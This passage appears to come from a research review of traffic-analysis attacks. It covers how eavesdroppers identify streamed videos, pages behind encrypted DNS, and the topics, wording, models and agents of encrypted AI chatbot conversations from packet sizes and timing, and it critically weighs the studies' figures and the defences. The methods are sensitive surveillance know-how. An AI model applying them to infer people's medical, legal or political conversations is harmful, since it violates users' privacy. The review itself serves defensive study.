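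Researchers responded with tools for finding such leaks. *Automated Black-Box Detection of Side-Channel Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Chapman and Evans, 2011) describes one that explores an application repeatedly and measures how easily an eavesdropper could distinguish its responses. Each application's developers still have to fix the leaks the tool finds.

### Streaming services with a fixed catalogue

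Streamed video is easier to recognise than speech because many viewers receive the same files. A streaming service cuts each video into segments, typically two to fifteen seconds long, and stores every segment at several quality levels. An action scene takes more data than a still one, so segment sizes vary within a video. Once the player has buffered some video, it usually fetches a new segment each time it finishes playing one. The eavesdropper sees a series of bursts whose sizes match the video's segments.

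*Beauty and the Burst* (Schuster, Shmatikov and Tromer, 2017) found that many videos have a unique pattern of bursts, and that a neural network could recognise the patterns from very coarse measurements.

In *Endangered Privacy*, Björklund and Duvignau (2025) covered the entire catalogues of Amazon Prime Video, Max and SVT Play, the streaming service of Sweden's public broadcaster. These contained 242,000 videos, compared with 42,000 in the largest earlier study they list, a 2017 study of Netflix. They could build their reference data without watching the videos, because the services make the segment sizes available to any player. Their program compares traffic bursts with this data and identifies a video only when enough matches fit continuous playback.

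| Eavesdropper's position | Streams tested | Identified within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| On the network, with ordinary HTTPS | 900 | 898 |
| On the network, with the viewer using a VPN | 840 | 835 |
| Within range of the viewer's Wi-Fi, with the same VPN streams | 840 | 719 |

Most of the failures over Wi-Fi involved Amazon streams, where the receiver had missed long stretches of traffic. The program never identified the wrong video, apart from a few duplicates of the same video under another title.

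It also raised no false alarms in about 490 hours of other traffic. Björklund and Duvignau pessimistically estimate that it would raise about one a month on a connection in constant use. At that rate, an internet provider monitoring 100,000 such connections would get more than 3,000 false alarms a day.

In a brief test with five videos, Mullvad's DAITA stopped the attack but at least doubled the amount of data sent. Björklund and Duvignau would prefer to change the player to keep a randomly varying reserve of video and sometimes fetch several segments together, so that bursts no longer match single segments. They have not tested this.

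### Platforms with hundreds of millions of videos

An observer can't realistically collect every video on a site where anyone can upload. Walsh, Barton and Kölsch (2025), in *Improved Open-World Fingerprinting Increases Threat to Streaming Video Privacy*, studied this harder case using four-minute recordings of traffic from Vimeo, a video-sharing site. They monitored 60 videos, recording each 90 times. They also recorded more than 76,000 other videos once each as background, and used 64,000 of these in the test set. They tested both ordinary HTTPS traffic and Tor traffic, and for Tor they assumed the observer already knew the user was watching Vimeo.

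Their starting point was a neural network trained on the monitored videos and a sample of the others. Such networks can be very confident about a video that they have never seen, which causes false alarms. Walsh and colleagues tried several remedies:

- They averaged the predictions of ten variants of the network, which may disagree about unfamiliar videos.
- They blended pairs of training examples, so that the network's confidence would change more gradually between one video and another.
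- They added artificial near-misses to the training data, labelled as unmonitored.

They trained and tested each combination 20 times. The table shows the average number of false alarms per million unmonitored videos.

| Connection | Recall | Original network | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 50% | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| HTTPS | 90% | 156 | 36 |
| Tor | 50% | 25 | 6.3 |
| Tor | 90% | 14,179 | 9,404 |

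These are large improvements, especially for an observer who can accept missing half of the visits. But the figure of 0.8 comes from a single false alarm across the 20 tests, which all used the same 64,000 background videos, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

Walsh and colleagues then used Wang's r-precision to calculate how large a site could be before its size made alarms unreliable. If people watched every video equally often, r would be the number of unmonitored videos, N, divided by 60. Ignoring alarms that name the wrong monitored video, this gives:

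N = 60 × (recall / false-positive rate) × (1 / precision − 1)

With 50% recall and the best false-positive rates, half of the alarms would be correct on a site with 37.5 million videos over HTTPS, or 4.8 million over Tor. Vimeo had about 650 million videos in 2023, but an observer using four-minute recordings could rule out all except the 150 million or so that lasted at least four minutes. By the same formula, 20% of the alarms would then be correct over HTTPS and 3% over Tor. Raising recall to 90% would reduce the HTTPS share to 1%.

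Walsh and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of YouTube's videos receive almost 94% of its views. On average, a video in that group gets more than 20 times the views it would get if views were spread evenly, while one outside it gets about a sixteenth. Precision would therefore be better than the formula gives for popular videos and worse for obscure ones, which may include the most sensitive. Monitoring only popular videos is difficult because the set of popular videos changes from day to day.

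Walsh and colleagues found two further problems for the observer that were not obvious from closed-world accuracy. One was that classifiers trained in one location often produced more false positives in another. They trained classifiers in ten data centres around the world, and accuracy over HTTPS stayed above 99% for every pair of training and test locations. But when they tested the classifiers against the large background set, recorded in the western United States, seven of the nine trained elsewhere had more than double the false-positive rate of the one trained locally. The classifier trained in southern Africa had 50 times the local rate. These tests used a simpler classifier, so they show the relative effect of location, not the best rate an observer could achieve. The effect is possibly because players choose a different quality level when network conditions change, and so download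 segments of different sizes.

The other problem was short recordings. With 30 seconds of HTTPS traffic, the original network was still 98% accurate in a closed world, but its false-positive rate at 50% recall was about ten times as high as with four minutes. A short recording can also match more videos, since it might be the start of a longer video. Walsh and colleagues estimated the combined effect for a site of Vimeo's size with YouTube's mix of video lengths. Cutting recordings from four minutes to 20 seconds would increase the number of unmonitored videos that set off an alarm from about 700 to about 58,000.

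These results are compatible with Björklund and Duvignau's. A subscription service's catalogue is small enough for observers to collect in full, so viewers rarely watch anything unfamiliar to them, whereas almost everything on an upload site is new to them. As with websites, prior knowledge would make it easier to monitor one person than everyone.

### Encrypted DNS and its padding

Opening a page usually causes several DNS lookups, because its images and advertisements often come from other domains. Even when the lookups are encrypted, their sizes and order may identify the page.

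In *Encrypted DNS ⟹ Privacy?*, Siby, Juarez and colleagues (2019) tested fingerprinting on encrypted DNS traffic from up to 1,500 pages. Classifiers designed for web traffic did poorly because DNS messages are small and similar. On 700 pages, Deep Fingerprinting had an F1 score of 0.51, while a classifier that counted short sequences of message sizes scored 0.87 and needed 124 times less data than attacks on web traffic. An observer who sees only someone's DNS traffic could therefore work out many of the pages they visit. In an open-world test with 5,000 pages, the F1 score was about 0.7.

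The attack was sensitive to small differences in message size. Messages from a desktop computer were about 8 bytes longer on average than those from a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and a classifier trained on traffic from one scored almost zero on the other. Adjusting for the 8 bytes raised the scores to between 0.54 and 0.61. This sensitivity gives users little protection, because Siby and colleagues could tell from the traffic which DNS software was in use, and an observer could train a separate classifier for each kind of software.

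An existing DNS padding standard recommends rounding queries up to multiples of 128 bytes and responses up to multiples of 468. After Siby and colleagues reported the attack to Cloudflare, which runs a large DNS service, the company began padding its responses, but only to multiples of 128 bytes. The table shows how well several protections worked on 700 pages.

| Protection | F1 score of the attack |
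|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| Padding to multiples of 128 bytes | 0.69 |
| Recommended padding | 0.43 |
| Padding to multiples of 128 bytes, with an ad blocker | 0.33 |
| All messages the same size (simulated) | 0.07 |
| DNS through Tor | 0.03 |

The ad blocker helped as much as the larger padding, probably because it prevented many of the lookups that made pages distinctive.

Tor protects DNS lookups much better than it protects web pages. A lookup or its answer fits into one or two cells, so rounding to whole cells removes most of the differences in size, whereas a web page fills hundreds or thousands of cells. Sending lookups over Tor also used less data than padding every message to the length of the longest. However, the classifier's mistakes fell into six groups of pages, and an observer could still identify a page's group with reasonable accuracy.

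Padding also leaves timing exposed. *Padding Ain't Enough* (2020) describes an attack that identifies websites from padded DNS traffic by combining timing with message sizes, and concludes that padding alone is insufficient.

### Why some services are easier to fingerprint

All these services sent messages whose visible sizes depended on their content, but that alone did not make the content easy to identify. Video was easier to identify than voice, in large part because a video segment has the same size every time someone streams it at the same quality. People never say a sentence in quite the same way twice, so Wright and colleagues could look only for an approximate match. Identifying video becomes much harder when a different connection or device changes the sizes.

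The number of possibilities also matters. An observer can collect the response to every option on a menu, or every video in a subscription catalogue, but not everything on YouTube or everything a caller might say. By this reasoning, a smart speaker's stock reply to a common command should be easier to fingerprint than its answer to an unusual question, and AI responses written afresh for each user should also be harder to fingerprint.

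The amount of extra data needed to hide sizes varies just as much. Rounding up the size of a DNS response adds at most a few hundred bytes. Video segments are so large that heavy padding could cancel many of the savings that lead services to use a variable bit rate, as Björklund and Duvignau point out.

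## What the encrypted traffic of AI services reveals

Since 2024, researchers have inferred the topics of encrypted AI conversations, and sometimes much of their wording, even though a chatbot writes a new answer each time, which should make fingerprinting hard. They could do this partly because most AI services send an answer in far smaller pieces than websites or video players do, and the size of each piece can reveal the length of a word. Chatbots also phrase their answers more predictably than people speak, which makes their wording easier to infer.

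The possible harm is also greater in that a chatbot writes its answer for one person and may repeat the symptom or legal problem that the person described. A web page is usually public, and fingerprinting reveals only that someone opened it.

### How streaming exposes word lengths

The large language models behind chatbots generate text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A long answer can take many seconds, so most services stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it.

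TLS adds only a small, fixed number of bytes to each piece of data it encrypts, so an observer can still work out that piece's length (McDonald and Bar Or, *Whisper Leak*, 2025).

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that this exposes the length of every token in a streamed answer. One of the paper's example sentences is "I need more details about your rash." Models usually treat the space before a word as part of the token, so "need" counts as five characters. The table shows the packet sizes an observer would record if the service added 100 bytes of other information to each packet. Some services send only the newest token each time, while others resend the whole answer so far.

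| Token | Characters | Packet size, newest token only | Packet size, whole answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| need | 5 | 105 | 106 |
| more | 5 | 105 | 111 |
| details | 8 | 108 | 119 |
| about | 6 | 106 | 125 |
| your | 5 | 105 | 130 |
| rash | 5 | 105 | 135 |
| . | 1 | 101 | 136 |

Both columns of packet sizes reveal the same sequence of lengths. On Tor, each of these messages would fit in one 514-byte cell, so all eight would look alike except for their timing.

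The user's question normally travels as one message, which reveals only its total length. But the answer often repeats the question or makes it obvious.

Weiss and colleagues examined 16 AI services in early 2024. Eleven of them, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, exposed token lengths, and another three may have. Google's Bard and GitHub's Copilot did not.

### From word lengths to sentences

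A sequence of lengths fits a great many sentences. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a sentence missing two nouns, one of four letters and one of five. English nouns of those lengths can complete it in almost 800,000 ways.

To find the most likely wording, the researchers trained language models to translate token lengths into English, using about 550,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. When guessing a sentence, the models also used their guess for the previous one.

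The researchers tested this on 10,000 other GPT-4 answers. They scored each guess by how close its meaning was to the original, with 1 for a perfect match, and counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

| Part of the answer | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.9 | Every character correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening segment (roughly the first sentence) | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Whole answer | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

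According to the paper's summary, the method reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Both figures are for the opening segment only. A reconstruction that scores just above 0.5 can also count as a success despite being a poor match. In one case, with a score of 0.53, a sentence about foods that help with mental focus became one about foods that help with weight loss.

Even so, an observer who recovers only the first sentence may learn the subject of the conversation, because chatbots often begin by restating the question. This pattern is also one reason the method works. When Weiss and colleagues trained a model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers, its success rate on opening segments fell to 5%.

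They also tested the method on captured traffic from real services. It succeeded on 38% of opening segments from the ChatGPT website, 53% from the specialised chatbots in OpenAI's marketplace and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot. It succeeded on only 18% from OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use, because the API sent tokens in pairs. The researchers had trained only on GPT-4's answers, so they take the Copilot result as evidence that the method transfers between assistants. However, Copilot also used GPT-4, so this is a weak test of transfer.

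Unlike the earlier attack on phone calls, the method does not need a list of sentences to look for. It correctly guessed a sentence about the Greek economic crisis and small businesses in Athens, although its training data did not include that topic.

### What faster generation gives away

Techniques that speed up language models create another leak. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is much quicker than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, and drafting resumes from there.

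Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time. If the answer counts from 1 to 100, nearly every draft is correct and the tokens arrive in quick groups. If the answer is a list of random numbers, most drafts are wrong and the tokens arrive slowly. The timing of the traffic therefore depends on how predictable the text is.

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found signs of such techniques in commercial services. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, but the April 2024 version was twice as fast on the easy ones. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI was using, but an observer can use the timing difference without knowing that.

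They first tested open-source systems with five speed-up techniques. Using timing alone, they could tell whether a simulated user was asking for medical advice or programming help. After several exchanges, they were right 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the technique.

On commercial models, Carlini and Nasr began with the easier task of telling two known requests apart. One asked for the first 50 numbers in order, and the other for 50 random numbers. They identified the request correctly 94.7% of the time with GPT-3.5, but only 60% with Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each packet's size revealed how many tokens it contained, and using the sizes to correct the timing raised their accuracy with Claude to 100%.

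They then tested the ChatGPT website, using both timing and packet sizes. From a single answer, they could tell medical questions from programming questions 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. They also asked for stories in ten languages and identified the language 49% of the time with GPT-4 and 48% with GPT-4o, compared with 10% for guessing.

Timing is a noisy signal because busy servers and networks also cause delays. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) used packet sizes instead. When the large model accepts several drafted tokens, the service often sends them together in one larger packet, so packet sizes show roughly where the drafts succeeded.

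Wei and colleagues imagined a medical chatbot and an observer who knows the 50 questions patients might ask. They recorded the answers to each question up to 30 times, trained a classifier and tested it on new answers to the same questions. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for four versions of speculative decoding. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| Version | How it drafts tokens | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
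|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Looks up similar text in a database | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | Uses a smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Reuses word sequences from earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | Predicts from the large model's internal state | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Accuracy fell at the higher temperature for most versions because answers to the same question varied more.

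The attack was much weaker when patients asked the same questions in different words, with best results of 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE. Website fingerprinting has a similar weakness, since a classifier trained on one page of a site often fails to recognise another page of the same site.

Wei and colleagues tested EAGLE over the internet, with the server more than 1,500 miles from the user. The attack was 77.6% accurate using packet sizes at the lower temperature, but only 14.4% accurate using the gaps between packets. It also worked when every token was padded to the same length, because a packet with three tokens was still larger than a packet with one.

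### Recovering both sides of a conversation

Token lengths and the pattern of successful drafts reveal different things about an answer. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines them to try to recover the user's question as well as the answer.

The researchers first compared seven common ways of delivering AI answers. Only the major vendors' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which by then grouped and padded their answers, had full protection. They tested an example of each of the other six with about 5,000 to 10,000 conversations. Some conversations asked for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and others concerned clauses in legal documents. A classifier had to choose among ten topics in each field.

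The attack's accuracy on medical conversations ranged from 73% for the GPT-4o API to 98% for the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. On legal conversations, it ranged from 81% for GPT-4o to 93% for DeepSeek. The number of tokens in each group was alone enough to identify 73% of medical topics on DeepSeek's chatbot. For GPT-4o, using only these counts was barely better than guessing, so nearly all of that leak came from the lengths.

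How a company built a product on someone else's model also affected how much its traffic revealed. The GPT-4o API usually sent two tokens at a time. When the researchers built a GPT chatbot that passed tokens to the user one by one, their accuracy in identifying medical topics rose from 73% to 92%.

To recover the wording, NetEcho searches conversations the attacker has held with the same service for those whose traffic most resembles the victim's. Language models then write an answer and a question that fit both these examples and the victim's traffic. The method assumes the attacker knows which service and model the victim is using.

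The researchers report that NetEcho recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. They compared the recovered text with the original by characters, words and meaning. The table averages these three measures of similarity for two of the services. The second column shows how similar the attacker's own examples already were to the original, before NetEcho generated any text.

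| Text to recover | Attacker's own examples | NetEcho, DeepSeek's chatbot | NetEcho, GPT-4o API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 80% | 84% | 82% |
| Medical answers | 57% | 65% | 64% |
| Legal questions | 42% | 52% | 53% |
| Legal answers | 63% | 91% | 64% |

The high score for medical questions is mostly due to the test, because the questions followed such a similar pattern that any question on the right topic would have scored almost as well. The strongest result is for legal answers on DeepSeek's chatbot, where NetEcho's output came close to the original text. NetEcho gained almost nothing on legal answers from the GPT-4o API.

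Zhang and colleagues also report that NetEcho succeeded with 95% of conversations, but they counted any similarity of 50% or more as success. On the medical data, the attacker's own examples would often have met that threshold.

### Spotting a chosen topic

An observer doesn't need to read people's messages to find out who is discussing a forbidden subject. McDonald and Bar Or, at Microsoft, tested this kind of surveillance on 28 models from a range of providers. The task resembles an open-world website fingerprinting test in which the observer monitors a single page.

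Their target topic was whether money laundering is legal. They phrased the question in 100 ways and put each version to each model 100 times. For the background, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, once each. They trained classifiers on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in new wording.

The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put the score for random guessing at 50%. They write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but in their results table only 13 scored 98.0% or more, and 17 scored at least 97.1%. The lowest score was 71.2%.

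The table gives the best score for five of the models, along with the best scores from packet sizes alone and from timing alone.

| Model | Estimated tokens per message | Best score | Sizes only | Timing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini (from OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
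| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% | 70.5% | 67.7% |

When a service sent one token at a time, packet sizes usually revealed the topic. For Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which grouped their tokens, timing was about as informative as size, or more so. Grouping does not explain all the differences between models. The attack scored about 99% on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent more than four tokens per message, but 77.5% on Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent about one.

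Random variation in the model's wording greatly weakened most of the attacks by Wei and colleagues, but it made no clear difference when McDonald and Bar Or tested GPT-4o. This is possibly because McDonald and Bar Or trained their classifiers on about 8,000 varied answers on one topic, while Wei and colleagues used 30 answers to each question. McDonald and Bar Or's results on GPT-4o also kept improving as they added training data, and their collection eventually held 121,111 conversations.

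To represent surveillance of a large population, McDonald and Bar Or estimated precision with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 models, estimated precision was 100% at 5%, 10% and 20% recall. If 50 people in half a million conversations asked about money laundering, an observer with 20% recall would find ten of them and flag nobody else. For eight of the models, estimated precision was 100% even at 50% recall. These figures are projections from a much smaller test, and the researchers advise interpreting them conservatively. They collected all their data before several providers changed their services in response to the findings.

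### Agents and the people who use them

In an AI agent, a language model plans a series of steps and uses tools such as web search. The agent's traffic reflects those steps as well as the text it writes. For example, an agent that creates a picture may stream a short description, pause while it generates the image, and then send a large burst of data. An agent that searches the web produces one burst when it retrieves pages and another when it summarises them.

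In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a classifier, AgentPrint, to recognise these patterns. It distinguished five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. When users could choose only from 50 known agents, AgentPrint identified the agent with an average F1 score of 0.866. When they could also use agents absent from its training data, the median score for the known agents stayed above 0.80.

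The agents a person uses can reveal something about them. Someone who regularly uses an agent for diagnosing illness may be a doctor or a patient, and someone who uses one for debugging software is probably a programmer. The researchers therefore tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used over time. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and allowed three guesses. If the groups were equally common, three random guesses would include the right one 25% of the time.

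| People | Number | Right within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users in jobs where AI is especially useful | 3,306 | 73.9% |
| Simulated users in all 923 occupations | 5,538 | 58.9% |
| Real participants | 49 | 69.1% |

The simulated users came from a database of occupations and their typical tasks. For the real participants, Zhang and colleagues relied on the agents each person preferred to use. Their guesses became more accurate as they observed more of a person's agents.

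### Models, types of request and teams of agents

Each of these studies used its own data, which makes the results hard to compare. In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, released a common data set covering several kinds of inference. They put 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, giving 60,000 interactions. They also recorded teams of two to five AI agents working together on tasks such as fixing software, analysing contracts and answering clinical questions. The paper reports 2,838 team runs in its abstract but 3,970 in its description of the data.

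The abstract also reports accuracies of 97.7% for identifying the model, 76.7% for the type of prompt and up to 90.7% for the team's task, but doesn't specify the settings. The experiments in the body of the paper give somewhat lower figures.

| What the observer infers | Setting | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models | New prompts, one recording per model and prompt | 95.7% | 10% |
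| Which of 20 models | Larger set of models | 92.2% | 5% |
| Which of 6 types of prompt | New prompts, known model, answer traffic only | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of 10 team tasks | Agents communicate directly with one another | 85.3% | 10% |
| Which of 10 team tasks | One agent coordinates the others | 86.0% | 10% |

All the tests were closed-world, and the researchers ran the models on their own server instead of using commercial services.

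Knowing the model helps an attack such as NetEcho, which has to imitate the model the victim is using. The classifier could even tell apart two models built on Qwen3-14B, because further training had changed how one of them answered. The pattern of bursts was the most useful information, giving 94.2% accuracy on its own.

The types of prompt included requests for summaries, computer code, mathematical reasoning and logical reasoning. The length of the request alone was enough to identify the type 51.7% of the time. A request for a summary was typically about ten times as long as a request for code. Pouryousef and colleagues considered this too easy a clue, since users can change a request's length without changing its purpose. They therefore emphasised the test on answers alone, which was also more accurate. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, probably because models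 answer both in a series of similar steps.

An observer who saw only the traffic between one agent and its model could identify the team's task 66.5% of the time when the agents communicated directly, and 78% of the time when one agent coordinated the rest. Packet sizes helped a great deal, but with every measure of size removed, accuracy was still 54.0% and 58.7% in the two arrangements.

However, the classifier had partly learned how the agents were organised. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on one arrangement and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

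## Whether the AI results would hold outside the laboratory

Deep Fingerprinting was 98% accurate on laboratory traffic, but only 70% accurate in Jansen's 2026 test on real Tor users' visits to 100 popular sites, even with the better training data. Nobody has run a comparable test of the AI attacks. Researchers generated all the traffic for those studies themselves, usually with automated programs, as in the early work on Tor. The questions raised about the Tor results therefore apply to the AI results too, although some differences between AI answers and web pages help the observer and others help the user.

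### Web pages and AI answers as targets

| | Web page over Tor | Streamed AI answer over ordinary HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Hidden from observers near the user | Usually visible from the server's address |
| Sizes | Whole cells only | Nearly exact, unless the service groups or pads tokens |
| Second visit | Mostly the same files | A newly written answer, often in similar words |
| What an observer can collect in advance | The page itself | Answers to questions the observer has guessed |
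| What makes training data out of date | Changes to the page | New models and new ways of sending tokens |

The first two rows favour the observer. While building AgentPrint, Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website used a limited set of addresses for hours at a time, so an observer can pick out its traffic before classifying anything. The classifier then only has to avoid false alarms on other conversations with that service, not on everything the user does online. Pouryousef and colleagues hid the server addresses from their classifiers, which made identifying the model harder than it would often be in practice.

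AI services can answer the same question differently each time, but this variation gives users only limited protection. In the NetEcho study, Zhang and colleagues sent the same questions twice and compared the traffic. DeepSeek's traffic barely changed. GPT's answers were similar enough for the text lengths to match well, although a few arrived in rapid bursts, so the number of tokens in each group was not repeatable. McDonald and Bar Or collected their main data at a high temperature, 1.0, and their classifiers still recognised the target.

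Varied answers caused more trouble for classifiers that identify the model. Pouryousef and colleagues trained one under fixed settings and then tested it under different ones.

| Change in the test | Accuracy in identifying the model |
|---|---|
| None | 93.2% |
| Temperature of 0.3 | 75.0% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 88.8% |
| Temperature of 1.5 | 80.0% |
| Extra instructions around each prompt, with the same meaning | 69.5% |

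An observer could probably recover some of this loss by training on several settings, as with the mismatched browsers and networks in early Tor experiments. Adding more candidate models reduced accuracy less, from 98.5% with five models to 92.2% with 20. However, the accuracy of a simpler classifier that used 35 measurements instead of 168 fell from 76.0% to 48.8%.

### What 100% precision means

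The doubt about base rates is stronger for AI conversations than for Tor, because the tests have been much smaller. McDonald and Bar Or projected 100% precision for 17 models at up to 20% recall, with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic. They do not give the number of unrelated conversations in each test, but their results table allows an estimate. For four of the models, projected precision at 50% recall is 10.5%. Rearranging the r-precision formula gives the false-positive rate behind that figure:

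FPR = 0.5 × (1/0.105 − 1) / 10,000 ≈ 0.043%

This is one false alarm in about 2,340 conversations, a fifth of the study's 11,716 unrelated questions. Two other values in the same column, 3.8% and 2.8%, match three and four false alarms in a test of that size.

A projection of 100% therefore probably means the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 conversations. By the 3/n rule, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.13%. The table shows the resulting precision at 10,000 to 1.

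| Recall | Projection with no false alarms | Projection with one false alarm | Lowest plausible precision with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 100% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 10.5% | 3.8% |

The published projection of precision for Claude 3 Haiku falls from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10% recall because of a single false alarm. In the earlier example of half a million conversations, the ten correct alarms could come with about 640 false ones.

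The last column gives lower limits, and the true precision could be far higher. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they extrapolated from a small test and that real traffic may differ, but argue that "the consistency across models suggests genuine risk". The consistency does provide some evidence. If the 17 tests with no false alarms at 20% recall were independent and the models shared one false-positive rate, the tests could be pooled into one of almost 40,000 conversations, and the lower limit on precision would rise from 1.5% to about 21%. But every model received questions from the same collection, so any kind of question missing from it was missing from all 17 tests. Pooling the 17 also leaves out the 11 models whose classifiers did raise false alarms at 20% recall.

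Showing at least 90% precision at 20% recall would require testing about 1.35 million unrelated conversations without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or's larger collection for GPT-4o had roughly 109,000, but they published only AUPRC scores for it. Those scores do not settle the matter, because AUPRC depends on how common the target topic is in the test data. In the main tests, about 2,000 conversations were about money laundering and 2,340 were not, so a score of 98% describes performance when almost half of all conversations are on that topic.

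### One question or a whole topic

The target that McDonald and Bar Or call a topic is narrow. All 100 phrasings concern the law on money laundering, and most are simply questions about whether it is illegal. Many are nearly identical, such as a question about whether money laundering is a crime and the same question asked "just out of curiosity". The researchers held out 20 phrasings at random in each trial, so most test questions probably closely resembled one in the training data. The experiment does not show whether the classifier would recognise other conversations on the subject, such as a request to summarise a news story about a bank scandal or a question about how to report a colleague. McDonald and Bar Or say they have not tried a wider set of questions.

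The unrelated questions may also have been too easy to reject. They were a random sample from Quora, on subjects such as rainbows and coding courses. Few would have asked whether some other financial practice is legal, though answers to those questions would probably look most like the target. Wang's test on Wikipedia articles showed how far precision can fall when the monitored and unmonitored pages are alike.

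NetEcho's results are some evidence that similar topics can be told apart. Its developers increased the number of legal topics from ten to 100 and collected about 80,000 conversations. The rarest topic had less than 1% as many examples as the most common. Accuracy was 92% on their GPT-based chatbot and 80% on the GPT-4o API, about the same as with ten topics, although the classifier had about 16 times as much data. But every conversation was about one of the 100 topics, so the experiment did not test whether the classifier could reject unfamiliar ones.

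### Small worlds

AgentPrint was tested on unfamiliar agents, but its dataset had only 428 traces from them, compared with 7,311 from the 50 monitored agents. A classifier that had no false positives on those 428 traces could still have a false-positive rate of 0.7%.

Low base rates are less of a problem when the observer monitors popular agents. The 50 monitored agents received two-thirds of all visits to the 500 most popular agents in OpenAI's store. Agents whose use reveals something sensitive are rarer. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to assess 12,432 agents with more than 1,000 conversations each. The model classified 110 as directly revealing a user's health status and 25 as directly revealing political orientation.

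The choice of conversations also favoured AgentPrint. The researchers excluded agents with no special tools, wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main functions, and discarded text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters. People may also use a specialised agent for ordinary chat, and AgentPrint was most likely to confuse agents whose traffic was plain text.

Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark is further from real surveillance, since all its tests were closed-world. The researchers ran the main models, which had roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), on their own server. They used recorded start and end times to separate each interaction from other traffic. For the teams of agents, they captured traffic on the server's internal connection, which avoided the delays of an outside network. The benchmark is useful for comparing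 attacks under equal conditions, but its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well those attacks would work against large commercial services.

### Services that change

On Tor, Shadbeh and colleagues found that every classifier they tested became much less accurate within six months. None of the four most recent AI studies (Whisper Leak, NetEcho, AgentPrint and the 2026 benchmark) trained a classifier on traffic from one period and tested it on traffic from a later one. NetEcho and AgentPrint divided their data at random, so their classifiers were trained on conversations from the same period as the test data. SEROA (2026), which concerns other encrypted traffic, cites recent evaluations in which random splits substantially overestimated accuracy on later traffic.

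A short delay between training and testing would not be enough to test for drift. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) trained a classifier on the earliest 70% of a four-week collection of encrypted traffic. The classifier's F1 score rose from 0.768 to 0.791 over the final six days. The paper concluded that four weeks is too short to show drift, and withdrew its claim that the method resists it.

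AI services may change more abruptly than web pages. Weiss and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's API assumed that every packet held exactly two tokens. By the time of the NetEcho study, the number varied, although about 98% of packets still held two. Several providers also changed their streaming between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. Such a change can affect all of a provider's conversations at once, whereas a website redesign affects only that site's pages.

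But retraining can be cheap. The NetEcho team spent about $40 on its initial conversations with DeepSeek and GPT-4o. Usage limits may be a bigger obstacle to collecting data on agents. OpenAI allowed 40 requests every three hours during the AgentPrint study, so one account would need about 23 days to produce 7,311 conversations.

### Other networks and other traffic

None of the four studies tested whether a classifier trained on one network works on another. This is most doubtful for AgentPrint, because it adapts the design of Robust Fingerprinting, including the division of traffic into short time slots, and Robust Fingerprinting failed on Tor when the network changed. All of AgentPrint's traffic came from three computers in Singapore. Attacks that rely on packet sizes should work better on other networks, because those sizes reflect the lengths of words, which do not change with distance.

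NetEcho argues that its results already reflect ordinary network noise because the tests used live commercial services. But part of the data was reconstructed from the text the services returned, not from captured packets, so some of that noise may be missing. The paper also simulated worse conditions by removing 10% of packets and randomly moving another 10%. Accuracy on medical topics stayed near 98% for DeepSeek's chatbot but fell from 92% to 16% for the GPT-based one.

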